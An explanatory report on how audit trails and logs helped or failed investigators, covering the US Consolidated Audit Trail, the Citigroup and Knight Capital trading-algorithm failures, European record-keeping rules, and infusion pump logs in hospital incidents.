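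The detailed reconstruction mattered more for the argument that pauses work, because the staff cited the E-mini's rebound after its five-second stop. That argument is weaker if the late trade reports explain the recovery. The reconstruction was also relevant to limiting how programs like the one the staff blamed can trade, which would have been a direct response to that algorithm. The CFTC proposed registration and testing rules for algorithmic traders in 2015, withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general risk principles for exchanges instead. The other major response was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a better trading record that the SEC proposed 20 days after the crash. It does not cover futures.

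Heavy selling at the opening on 24 August 2015 severely tested the price bands, setting off almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because pauses in those shares made the funds hard to price. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

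## What has the US Consolidated Audit Trail delivered for its cost?

The SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) so that the next inquiry into a market crash could start from one source instead of dozens. The project took about 14 years, and its annual budget at one point exceeded four times the SEC's original estimate. Most of its publicly documented benefits are fraud cases. Its best-documented use in explaining a market event was for the 2021 surge in GameStop shares, but SEC staff had to work with an incomplete CAT, and academics disputed their method.

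### How the CAT follows an order

Exchanges and brokers send the CAT a report whenever they receive, create, pass on, change, cancel or execute an order. The reports cover listed shares, listed options and shares that trade only over the counter. FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of FINRA, runs the database and links the reports.

Linking matters because an order often passes through several firms. Suppose an investor asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A sends the order to Broker B, which sends an order for 600 shares to one exchange and an order for 400 to another. At each handover, the sender and the receiver report the same reference number. FINRA CAT follows these numbers from firm to firm, a method the SEC calls a "daisy chain approach", and ties the whole chain to one order code. If Broker B reports a wrong number, the chain breaks until Broker B corrects it.

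A second code identifies the customer across brokers, which the records of the 2010 crash could not do reliably. Each broker scrambles the customer's taxpayer number and sends only the result to a separate part of the system, which converts it into the code. The CAT therefore never stores the taxpayer number. The same number always produces the same code, so an investor's orders at three brokers all carry one code.

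Regulators now receive unlinked CAT reports two days after a trade and linked data after six, according to CAT LLC (2026), the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the CAT. The deadlines were one day and five until an SEC order of March 2026 extended them, which saves $1.5 million to $2 million a year. Linked data arrives no sooner than it did under FINRA's old audit trail, although it now covers every exchange and includes options. The CAT does not let the SEC track trades in real time, although Better Markets (2026), an investor advocacy group, argues that the lack of a single database used to prevent the SEC from doing so.

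The CAT doesn't include futures trades or the orders that traders call out on exchange floors. The exchanges estimated that reporting floor orders would cost $64 million to $113 million a year in staff time. The SEC said that estimate was probably too high and set a July 2030 deadline for reporting these orders. The trade association SIFMA (2026) warns that if the SEC lets investors trade digital tokens that represent shares without using an exchange or broker, nobody will have to report those trades to the CAT.

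### Fourteen years of construction

The SEC's Rule 613, adopted in 2012, required the exchanges and FINRA to design and run the CAT together. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and in 2020 it set a schedule for brokers to start reporting in phases. Having lost patience with the exchanges, it also imposed deadlines that May, with financial penalties for missing them. FINRA shut down its old audit trail in September 2021, and the exchanges declared the CAT complete in July 2024.

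SIFMA blames the rush of those last four years for the system's weak cost controls. The exchanges blame the SEC, which they say changed its vision of the CAT over time, and they went to court to challenge what they considered the SEC's most expensive interpretations of the plan. Both complaints come from parties that have paid for the system, but the two parties agree that the body that decided what the CAT had to include was not paying for it.

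### What it costs per event

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year and to receive 58 billion records a day. The original 2025 budget was about $249 million, and the latest 2026 budget is about $147 million. In the first quarter of 2026 the CAT received an average of 788 billion events a day and a peak of 1.1 trillion.

Dividing each year's cost by its volume gives a rough unit price.

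| | 2016 estimate | 2025 budget | Latest 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $249 million | $147 million |
| Events per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 to 199 trillion | 199 trillion |
| Cost per million events | $3.82 | $1.25 to $1.62 | $0.74 |

For 2026, for example, 788 billion events a day over 252 trading days comes to about 199 trillion events, and dividing the $147 million budget by that total gives 74 cents per million events. The calculation assumes that the first-quarter pace lasts all year, that a "record" in the 2016 estimate means the same as an "event" today, and that the whole budget goes on handling events. The 2025 column assumes a volume between the 2024 total and the 2026 pace. All three columns use budgets or estimates instead of actual spending. They leave out what brokers spend on their own reporting systems, as well as $915 million that the exchanges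 and FINRA lent interest-free to build and run the CAT, little of which CAT LLC has repaid.

Even with those gaps, the table shows that the project ran over budget but handled far more data than planned. Volume grew to almost 14 times the forecast while cost grew to less than three times, so each event now costs about a fifth of what the SEC expected. Much of the growth in volume came from options. The median number of options quotes in the public feed rose from 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to about 244 billion in March 2025. However, a low cost per event does not mean the events were worth collecting, and most options quotes lapse without a trade.

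SIFMA mainly objects to how the cost is divided. Officially, brokers cover two-thirds and the exchanges and FINRA cover the rest. Brokers also fund FINRA, so SIFMA puts their real share at 80% or more, yet they have no vote on how the CAT operates. In July 2025 the 11th Circuit federal appeals court struck down this arrangement, objecting that it let the exchanges pass their own share on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new version that SIFMA considers essentially the same, and the industry has sued again. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) shows that SIFMA made the same complaint about the original model.

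### The fraud cases

Better Markets names three cases as misconduct that the SEC could not have uncovered without the CAT.

In December 2022 the SEC charged Lawrence Billimek, an employee of a large asset manager, and Alan Williams with front-running, which means trading ahead of someone else's large order to profit when that order moves the price. According to the SEC, Billimek told Williams what his employer was about to trade, and Williams traded the same shares first. The scheme made at least $47 million. SEC staff used the CAT to find Williams's trades and work out how he profited from them.

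Two years later the SEC charged Zachary Stevenson with spoofing in thinly traded shares. It alleged that he would take a position, place orders he did not intend to execute, sell once those orders had moved the price, and then cancel the orders. He made over $380,000. In August 2025 the SEC charged Justin Chen and Jun Zhen, who worked for a company that helped clients with their public filings. They allegedly traded on confidential news about those clients at least 13 times and made more than $2 million.

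The CAT probably mattered more in some of these cases than in others. The blue sheets, which the SEC still uses, identify the customer behind each completed trade, which is most of the evidence needed for an insider trading case. In its announcement about Chen and Zhen, the SEC credits the CAT only with helping staff analyse suspicious trading. Blue sheets don't include trade times, which help to prove front-running within a single day, or cancelled orders, which help to prove spoofing. Stevenson also spread his trading over several brokers, which the customer code should help to expose. But he sometimes used accounts in other people's names, which would carry those people's codes, so staff would have needed some other clue to connect them.

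The profits in the three cases add up to just over $49 million, a third of the CAT's 2026 budget. That sum understates the benefit because it excludes other cases and any fraud that the CAT deterred. Better Markets multiplies the 202 securities and investment frauds that US courts sentenced in 2025 by their median loss of $3.7 million, and compares the total of more than $750 million with a budget of $250 million. But that total includes frauds that order records might not help reveal, such as the sale of shares in an invented company. The comparison would need an estimate of how much of the loss the CAT prevents.

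None of the three cases involved a malfunctioning trading program. They gave the SEC grounds to punish particular people, which may protect other investors, but they did not lead to a safer program or a sturdier market. A better test of whether the CAT produces safety evidence is what happened when SEC staff used it to explain an event.

### The GameStop report

In January 2021 large numbers of small investors, many encouraging one another on Reddit, bought shares in GameStop, a struggling video game retailer. The price rose from under $20 at the start of the month to a peak of $483 on 28 January, when several brokers, including Robinhood, stopped their customers from buying more.

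In October 2021 SEC staff published a report that used CAT data to check whether a short squeeze had driven up GameStop's share price, as many commentators thought. Professional investors had bet heavily against the company by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. In a short squeeze, a rising price may make short sellers rush to buy shares back, which pushes the price higher. The staff found that short sellers' purchases were a small part of total buying, and that the price stayed high after the effect of those purchases should have faded. They concluded that enthusiasm for GameStop had kept the price up for weeks. The CAT data also showed that the number of accounts trading the shares rose from fewer than 10,000 on a typical day in early January 2021 to almost 900,000 on 27 January.

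Without order and account data, the staff could not have measured the short sellers' share of buying at all. The measurement still depended on deciding who the short sellers were, and academic critics objected to three of the staff's choices:

- The staff's sample began on 24 December 2020. Investors had built up large short positions in GameStop well before then, and trades from late December onwards would not reveal who held them.
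- The staff used account codes in place of customer codes. If a fund sold short through one broker and bought back through another, its two accounts would look like two unrelated traders.
- The staff used the median as a cut-off for which short sellers to count. The median depends on how many small accounts happen to be in the sample, so it is a poor guide to which positions were big enough to move the price.

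These objections mean that the CAT data, as the staff used it, can't rule out a short squeeze as firmly as the report implied, though they don't prove that one drove the price. The second problem arose because the CAT was built slowly, and brokers were not yet supplying the customer data behind the codes. Another problem remains in the finished system, where a report of a purchase does not show whether the buyer is closing a short position. In 2022 the SEC proposed that brokers mark such purchases, but it dropped the idea the following year.

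The report also took more than eight months, compared with less than five for the one on the 2010 crash, although the SEC had expected a consolidated trail to speed up this kind of work. The comparison is a little unfair because the CAT was only partly built and the two events raised different questions.

The staff suggested topics for regulators to consider but did not propose specific rules. The clearest safety measure that followed was to speed up settlement, the exchange of shares for money after a trade. Since May 2024, US share trades have settled in one day instead of two, which reduces the collateral that brokers must lodge with the clearing house, the institution that guarantees trades. A sudden demand for collateral had led Robinhood to halt purchases. The case for faster settlement therefore rested on the clearing house's collateral demands, and regulators could have made that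 case without the CAT.

The SEC has also used the CAT to write rules about ordinary trading. SIFMA points to four proposals from late 2022 and early 2023 on how brokers and exchanges handle and price share orders. The SEC adopted two of them in 2024 and withdrew the other two in 2025. These rules may save investors money, but they were meant to make trading cheaper and fairer rather than safer. CAT LLC also cites a 2026 staff study of how the options market has changed.

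### Less personal data and a shorter memory

The SEC has removed much of the data the CAT was meant to hold. In 2020 it excused brokers from reporting taxpayer numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data already in the system. A regulator who finds suspicious trading now sees a customer code and has to ask the broker who the customer is.

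The American Securities Association, an industry group, had campaigned for this. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Randall, 2026) quotes its president calling the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to hackers and to warrantless government surveillance. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action dispute the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. Better Markets replies that hackers could get the same details from banks and brokers, and that under the Supreme Court's third-party doctrine people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give a business. Neither reply is conclusive, because a database covering every investor is more valuable to hackers than one broker's files, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to extend the doctrine to mobile phone location records, partly because they reveal so much when they accumulate.

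The compromise seems to have reduced investigative power only a little, because it kept the customer code. Removing the code would have saved another $6.5 million to $9 million a year. According to CAT LLC, most brokers wanted to keep it because they expected regulators to send them many more requests for records without it.

Deleting old data may do more harm. The March 2026 order lets the exchanges delete CAT data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. CAT LLC expects this to save $23.5 million to $32 million a year, mostly in storage. Better Markets objects that the SEC generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case, so the evidence could disappear before the deadline. The same problem applies to studying crashes. The accusation against Navinder Sarao came almost five years after the 2010 crash, and Aldrich and colleagues tested it a year later.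 Both relied on futures data, but anyone reexamining a share market crash that late would find the CAT records deleted, unless staff had saved a copy during the first inquiry.

### Moving the CAT to the SEC

The exchanges, brokers and investor advocates mostly agree that regulators need the CAT. CAT LLC points out that no fallback exists now that FINRA has retired its old audit trail. The current dispute is over who should own and pay for the CAT.

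In an August letter to the exchanges, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) announced that SEC staff would draft a repeal of Rule 613 while keeping the reporting and the existing infrastructure. The SEC issued the formal proposal on 20 November. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chooses, and Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. SIFMA and the American Securities Association both support the plan.

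If the SEC paid for the CAT, it would have a reason to weigh the cost of each extra field it requests, which answers SIFMA's complaint. The CAT would also depend on Congress. CAT LLC has asked how regulators would oversee the market if Congress provided less than the system costs, and it notes that Congress recently abolished the SEC's reserve fund. The exchanges also want equal access to the data, repayment of their loans and a settlement of their property rights, since they jointly own the CAT.

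The SEC's proposed clock standards would limit what a future reconstruction could show. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two compliant brokers' clocks could therefore differ by 100 milliseconds, far longer than high-frequency programs take to react, so their timestamps might not show which broker sold first.

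The public can comment until 25 January 2027. If the SEC adopts the move, Atkins expects it would probably not be complete until late 2027.

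## What did firms' records show when a trading algorithm failed?

The Consolidated Audit Trail tracks an order from firm to firm but doesn't record anything about the program that created it. European rules go further, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to record software changes, keep records of their orders and review their systems every year. Two of the best-documented failures of a single firm's trading system happened at Citigroup in London in 2022 and at Knight Capital, an American broker, in 2012. In both cases, regulators used the firm's own files to explain the failure in detail. Both firms' systems had also produced warnings before the damage began, but nobody heeded them.

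### What European law requires firms to keep

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Detailed rules called regulatory technical standards (RTS) supplement it, and the UK kept them when it left the EU. Three of these standards require records.

| Standard | Who keeps the record | What it contains | How a regulator gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | Firms that trade by algorithm | Software changes, yearly self-assessments and, for high-frequency firms, every order | On request |
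| RTS 22 | Firms that carry out trades | A report on each completed trade, with a code for the person or algorithm behind it | Firms send it by the end of the next working day |
| RTS 24 | Exchanges and other trading venues | Every order, with its changes, cancellation or execution | On request |

RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is the rule that bears most directly on faulty algorithms. It requires a firm to record when it made each material software change, who made it, who approved it and what it altered. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent any order. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, goes further and expects firms to keep inventories of their algorithms and risk controls.

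For the yearly self-assessment, the firm's risk managers write a report on its algorithms and controls, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. RTS 6 doesn't require the firm to send the report to a regulator, so a regulator has to ask for it.

High-frequency firms must keep their order records for five years, while most CAT data must now be kept for three. The handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, also requires these firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of the international time standard and to timestamp events to the microsecond. The SEC's proposed tolerance of 50 milliseconds is 500 times looser. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* reports that a new EU clock regulation replaced the original on 2 March 2026.

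### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup received a request to sell futures on a world share index. A London trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the resulting risk. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

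One field on the screen should have exposed the mistake. It multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 08:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other warnings were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them together without scrolling down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, did not give the size. A final confirmation box did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

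Citigroup's trading program then rejected seven more orders worth $7 billion, which brought the amount blocked to $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that spread sales over the day. Once it began selling, other controls suspended 242 of its 284 orders. At 09:07 the trader noticed that the bank's risk figures looked wrong, and at 09:10:30 managed to cancel the basket. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

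Two monitoring teams had a chance to intervene before the trader did. The first team, covering for absent colleagues, received 284 alerts in six seconds about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff phoned other desks and checked news services to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts that reported suspended orders. That team emailed the first at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

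### Which records explained the failure

Neither notice labels its facts by source, but the contents of each type of record show where the facts could have come from.

| Finding | Where the evidence would be | Did record-keeping rules clearly require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares, at known times and prices | Exchanges' order records and the bank's trade reports | Yes |
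| The basket was worth $444 billion, and controls blocked $255 billion | The bank's order system | Not clearly, since the blocked orders never reached an exchange |
| The trader used the wrong box, and the price defaulted to −1 | The order system and the trader's own account | No |
| The trader overrode the soft blocks without reading all 711 warnings | The order system and the trader's own account | No |
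| Staff had loosened a price control from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and never reviewed it | The trading program's change history | Probably, if the setting counted as a material software change |
| The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket | A comparison of the London and New York settings | Partly, through the PRA's expected inventory |
| Monitoring staff did not act on the alerts | Monitoring screens, emails and staff rotas | Not clearly |

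As with the 2010 crash, investigators could identify the seller from order records but not the reason for the sale. They needed the internal files to show that the sale was a mistake and how it got past the bank's controls.

RTS 6 treats some of those files inconsistently. A firm that gives clients direct access to a market must record the alerts generated when it monitors their orders. For a firm's own trading, RTS 6 requires alerts but does not say as explicitly that the firm must keep them. The May 2022 orders fall into this second category because they were Citigroup's own.

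The regulators considered the missing basket limit the main failure. Citigroup's New York desk had one from May 2013. Logs could not have revealed that London lacked one, because a control that doesn't exist generates no entries. An up-to-date inventory of controls might have shown this, but an outside review in 2022 found that Citigroup's inventory omitted some of this order system's controls.

Within four days, Citigroup had cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. On 13 May it added a $4 billion hard limit on the whole basket. It made these changes two months before the PRA ordered an independent review and two years before the regulators published their notices, so the repairs depended on neither. The basket limit is still high enough to let through an erroneous basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times the size the trader intended.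 If the trader had picked a broad index, most of the individual orders would also be far below the $250 million limit.

Regulators' access to the records was slower. The PRA complained that Citigroup had delayed its case by at times producing incomplete documents. The PRA and the FCA fined the bank about £62 million in total.

### Four years of earlier warnings

In August 2020, long before the crash, Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in the order system. They warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market. That November a trader closed a soft-block pop-up without realising that a software update had put the wrong price limits on a basket. Traders saw these pop-ups so often that they had little reason to treat them as a sign of trouble.

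In March 2021 the bank gave the PRA a self-assessment that found weaknesses under all 11 headings the regulator had asked about and listed 59 repairs. The exercise had some value, because the bank fixed a significant majority of the problems its audits had raised. But a list of repairs does not show which missing control could turn a typing error into a market crash, and the bank hadn't added a basket limit in London by May 2022.

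Records failed in different ways in two other episodes. In one, traders changed a limit in one of the bank's pricing systems about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's policy required. The traders did not know they needed approval. Some record of the changes existed, because the bank could count them afterwards.

In the other case, Citigroup switched off some duplicate checks in its order router in January 2021, and a software bug disabled several more. In May the router sent an exchange more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed first. Citigroup's monitoring staff had seen no alerts because the check that would have raised them was among those disabled. An investigator relying on the alert log would have found nothing wrong, but a good record of software changes would have led them to the one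 in January. Citigroup's engineers found and fixed the cause within two days.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

The US rule that Knight broke was more about controls than records. Since July 2011, brokers with direct access to the markets have had to maintain controls that limit their risk, describe those controls in writing and review them regularly. Their chief executives must certify compliance each year.

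The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old feature called Power Peg in the program that sent Knight's orders to market. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and did not retest the feature.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code to join a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated an old feature called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached that server activated Power Peg. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the server bought 100 and kept buying, because it received no signal that the order was complete.

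In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight Capital ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others, and lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so the old code ran on those servers too.

From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that named the order program and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by making the emails part of its monitoring, or by having a second person check the installation.

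The emails were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. The SEC's order doesn't give the number of similar messages staff received on an ordinary morning, and if there were hundreds a day, 97 more would not have stood out. But anyone who knew the system and read one of the emails should have found it odd that it named a feature Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

No rule required Knight to generate the emails. The written description of its controls, which the rule did require, was much less useful. It left out important systems for months and, until July 2012, a trading desk that had already made erroneous trades. Reviewers had to correct the document before they could assess anything. They mostly confirmed that the listed controls existed and worked, and did not consider what would happen if the order program itself went wrong. The chief executive certified that Knight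 had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software procedures and controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under the rule.

RTS 6, which took effect more than five years after the failure, covers several of these weaknesses. Someone with authority must review any significant change to a live trading system before it happens, and the system must shut itself down after a set number of repeated trades. The automatic shutdown could have stopped Knight's losses early without anyone reading a log. The duty to record software changes would have helped less, because someone would still have had to notice that the record listed only seven of the eight servers as updated.

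### Trading races on the London Stock Exchange

Exchange records can also reveal costs that no single firm's failure would expose. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied races between fast traders. Suppose a firm is offering shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.01. Three rivals send orders to buy at the old price while the first firm tries to cancel its offer, and whoever reaches the exchange first wins. An ordinary order-book record would show one trade and no race, because it leaves out the messages that failed.

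The researchers used the exchange's message records, which include failed attempts. The records covered about 2.2 billion messages in 350 leading shares over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two firms sent messages about the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, at least one of them tried to trade, and at least one failed.

The researchers found about one race a minute in each of the 100 largest shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. A typical race was worth only half the smallest permitted price step, but the researchers estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is the weakest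 because it extends results from one exchange over 43 days to markets with different rules and traders.

The study supports keeping failed messages, but it is weaker evidence for MiFID II because its data predate the law by more than two years. Firms' own logs also could not have replaced the exchange's, because the 100-microsecond clock tolerance is at least ten times the most common race length.

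### How supervisors use the records

European regulators have published more about the quality of the records than about what they have learned from them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed the algorithmic trading rules in 2021, judged them broadly sound and proposed limited changes. Its regular reports on data quality and use describe errors in the trade reports and give examples of how national regulators use the data.

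The use of records that regulators describe most readily is detecting market abuse. In an earlier case, the FCA fined Citigroup £12.6 million for gaps in its surveillance. In the announcement, the FCA's enforcement director described a partnership in which the regulator and firms use data to detect suspicious trading. Regulators have also fined firms for late or wrong trade reports.

Regulators have relied more on asking firms directly about faulty algorithms. After the May 2022 crash, ESMA and national regulators sent questionnaires to a sample of firms about the controls that check orders before they reach the market. In January 2024 they began a coordinated review of those controls. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money, which described good practice and weaknesses in how those firms met RTS 6.

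No European supervisor appears to have published how many algorithm failures it has investigated with these records, or how many of those investigations found a cause or led to a repair. Enforcement cases are a poor substitute for these figures. The PRA's rules on algorithmic trading date from 2018, and the Citigroup case was its first enforcement action under them, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the regulator. Some useful work probably never becomes public, because a supervisor who reads a self-assessment and persuades a firm to tighten a limit has no reason to announce it.

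## What have medical device logs shown investigators?

Investigators have examined logs from hospital devices such as infusion pumps and blood glucose meters after deaths, a cardiac arrest and alleged crimes. The logs have usually shown what the machine did and when. Investigators learned why mostly by inspecting equipment, interviewing staff and asking the manufacturer what the device's messages meant. At one Welsh hospital, prosecutors treated missing entries as evidence that nurses had invented test results, and the case collapsed after a technician admitted altering the database without keeping notes.

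### How far the law requires a log

Device law mostly regulates how a device performs. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an infusion pump to deliver the set amount accurately, and to prevent or warn of a dangerous error in that amount. It has no general requirement for devices to keep an event log. The technical standards that manufacturers follow are more detailed, but mainly about alarms. *Risks to medication delivery using ambulatory infusion pumps*, a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, notes that a portable pump's alarm must reach at least 45 decibels at one metre. The general standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, originally set rules for alarm logs only for devices that had one.

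American law is similar for most devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to keep records of design, production and complaints. Its rule on electronic records, known as Part 11, requires a time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted an entry. But the rule applies to records that firms keep to satisfy the FDA, not to the log inside a hospital pump. FDA cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices log security events, but it is not binding.

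Some devices that take commands from software are an exception. In 2019 the FDA created a category for insulin pumps that can connect to another company's dosing program. These pumps must record every drug delivery, every command and the pump's confirmation of it, malfunctions, alarms and the responses to them, and each loss or return of the connection. The records are meant to let the companies involved audit what passed between their devices. An investigator would want much the same information, but the category is small, and none of the cases below involves such a pump.

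For most other devices, the manufacturer chooses what to log and how carefully to build the logging. In *Operational logging for medical devices*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) recalls working on software for a newborn ventilator. Colleagues often argued that they could develop its log less strictly than the parts that controlled air flow because the log was not safety-critical. Morgan had the impression that regulators looked at logging only where they considered it essential, but invited correction.

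That is one engineer's recollection, but it fits what English investigators found two years later. *Procurement, usability and adoption of 'smart' infusion pumps*, an investigation by HSSIB's predecessor, reports that the UK device regulator treats the software that downloads a pump's log as part of the device and scrutinises it, but that the log data falls outside its remit.

### What an infusion pump records

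An infusion pump delivers a drug to a patient at a set rate. A "smart" pump also holds a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits. Staff can override a soft limit but not a hard one. The log typically records the drug, dose, volume, rate and time, along with alarms and any warnings that staff overrode. Some pumps also log each keystroke.

The pump cannot observe the patient, so its log can be wrong about the dose. In 2018 three critical care patients in one English hospital group received too much fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. In one case a doctor meant to give 25 micrograms, but the pump emptied the syringe, which held about 600. Somebody had entered the wrong concentration when loading the syringe, so the pump delivered far too much liquid. A log of that event could correctly list the volume delivered and still show a dose of 25 micrograms. Staff noticed all three overdoses quickly,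 and none of the patients was seriously harmed.

A keystroke in a pump's log does not identify the person who pressed the key. HSSIB investigated the care of Stephen, a 45-year-old man with incurable cancer, whose portable pump stopped delivering morphine one night because of a blockage. The hospital downloaded the pump's history log, which, together with the ward's notes, gives a detailed sequence of events.

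| Time | Pump's history log | Ward's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | | A nurse checks the pump, which has delivered 9.2 ml, as expected. |
| 22:53 to 23:36 | The first blockage alarm sounds for 43 minutes, until someone silences it and restarts the pump. | |
| 00:15 | | A nurse finds Stephen asleep in his chair. |
| 00:18 to 01:47 | Three more alarms sound, for two to six minutes each. | |
| 02:05 | | A nurse assesses Stephen and finds no confusion or agitation. |
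| 02:10 | | A pump check is due, but there is no record of one. |
| 02:28 to 05:34 | Four more alarms sound, the last for an hour, until someone switches the pump off. | |

At that flow rate, the alarm took about 40 minutes to respond to a blockage, so investigators could work out that the blockage began at about 22:13, three minutes after the last check. By 04:34 the pump should have delivered 14.9 ml, but the log showed less than 9.3 ml. The warning light and message disappeared after each restart, which explains why nurses who visited between alarms saw nothing wrong. The log didn't show who had silenced the alarms. A coroner concluded that it was probably Stephen, who could reach the keys through the pump's locked case. Early that morning staff found him injured on the ground below an open window, and he died three weeks later, after catching COVID-19.

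In this case the log supported most of a causal explanation. It showed that the pump had worked as designed, and that the design let an alarm disappear even though no one had fixed the fault. HSSIB asked manufacturers to consider better ways of alerting staff, and the hospital reminded its staff to check pumps every four hours.

### The dopamine infusion

In *Difficulty Using Smart Pump Logs to Recreate a Patient Safety Event* (Ibey, Andrews and Ferreira, 2016), hospital staff describe their investigation of a cardiac arrest in July 2013. The patient was a 75-year-old man in intensive care after a massive bleed and a heart attack. He was receiving dopamine, which raises blood pressure, from a modular pump, in which a central control unit ran up to four pump modules, one for each drug.

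At about 1:35 p.m. the dopamine module raised an alarm and the display read "communication error". The nurse had never seen this message, and the display gave no instructions. The nurse tried to clear the alarm, switched the pump off and on, then disconnected, reconnected and reprogrammed the module. In about two minutes the patient's blood pressure fell from 109/50 to 60/30. His heart stopped, and staff called the resuscitation team at 1:40. He survived the resuscitation but remained very unstable.

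The investigators had to combine several records, each of which was incomplete.

| Record | What it contained | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Event log in each control unit | Keystrokes, alarms, and the start and stop of each infusion | Staff had to find the unit and download the log by cable. The log of one unit was not available. |
| Hospital server | Occasions when someone programmed a dose outside the drug library's limits, with serial numbers | It held nothing on three of the modules. |
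| Drug ordering system | The drugs that doctors had ordered | It had to be matched with the server data to work out which module gave which drug. |
| Patient's chart and staff interviews | Treatment and events at the bedside | They depended on what staff wrote down or remembered. |

After the arrest, staff had set aside only the control unit and module that displayed the error. Other equipment that had treated the patient was still in use around the hospital. To identify it, the investigators searched the server for the patient's record number and found that he had been connected to three control units and nine modules. The search worked only because someone had entered the number, which the pump did not require. *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information* found that between 29% and 34% of the smart pump data it examined was unusable because the patient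 or the drug was missing, mostly because of mistakes in entering the patient's number.

The event log was also hard to read. One entry consisted of codes for a network event and a disconnected unit, which the manufacturer had to translate as a "channel disconnect" error. The manufacturer's software couldn't line up events from several pumps, so the team plotted them by hand on a chart with a row for each module and time along the bottom.

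None of these records showed the cause. All the equipment passed the manufacturer's tests, but the team found fluff and green corrosion on the connectors that carry power and data between the units. Staff had been cleaning the pumps with disposable wipes, which were unsuitable for the connectors and had left fibres on them. The investigators concluded that the dirty contacts had triggered the "communication error" message. The manufacturer then explained that this message meant the module had lost contact with the control unit, and that the module was designed to keep delivering the drug at the set rate when this happened. The nurse's attempts to fix the problem, which included disconnecting the module, had therefore interrupted an infusion that would otherwise have continued.

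The hospital told nurses what the message meant and adopted the correct cleaning method. Both measures came from the inspection and the manufacturer's explanation, and the investigators could probably have reached them without rebuilding the timeline. The logs may have helped them look in the right place. The investigation had started with only one module, but both dirty connections involved a second one, between the control unit and the dopamine module.

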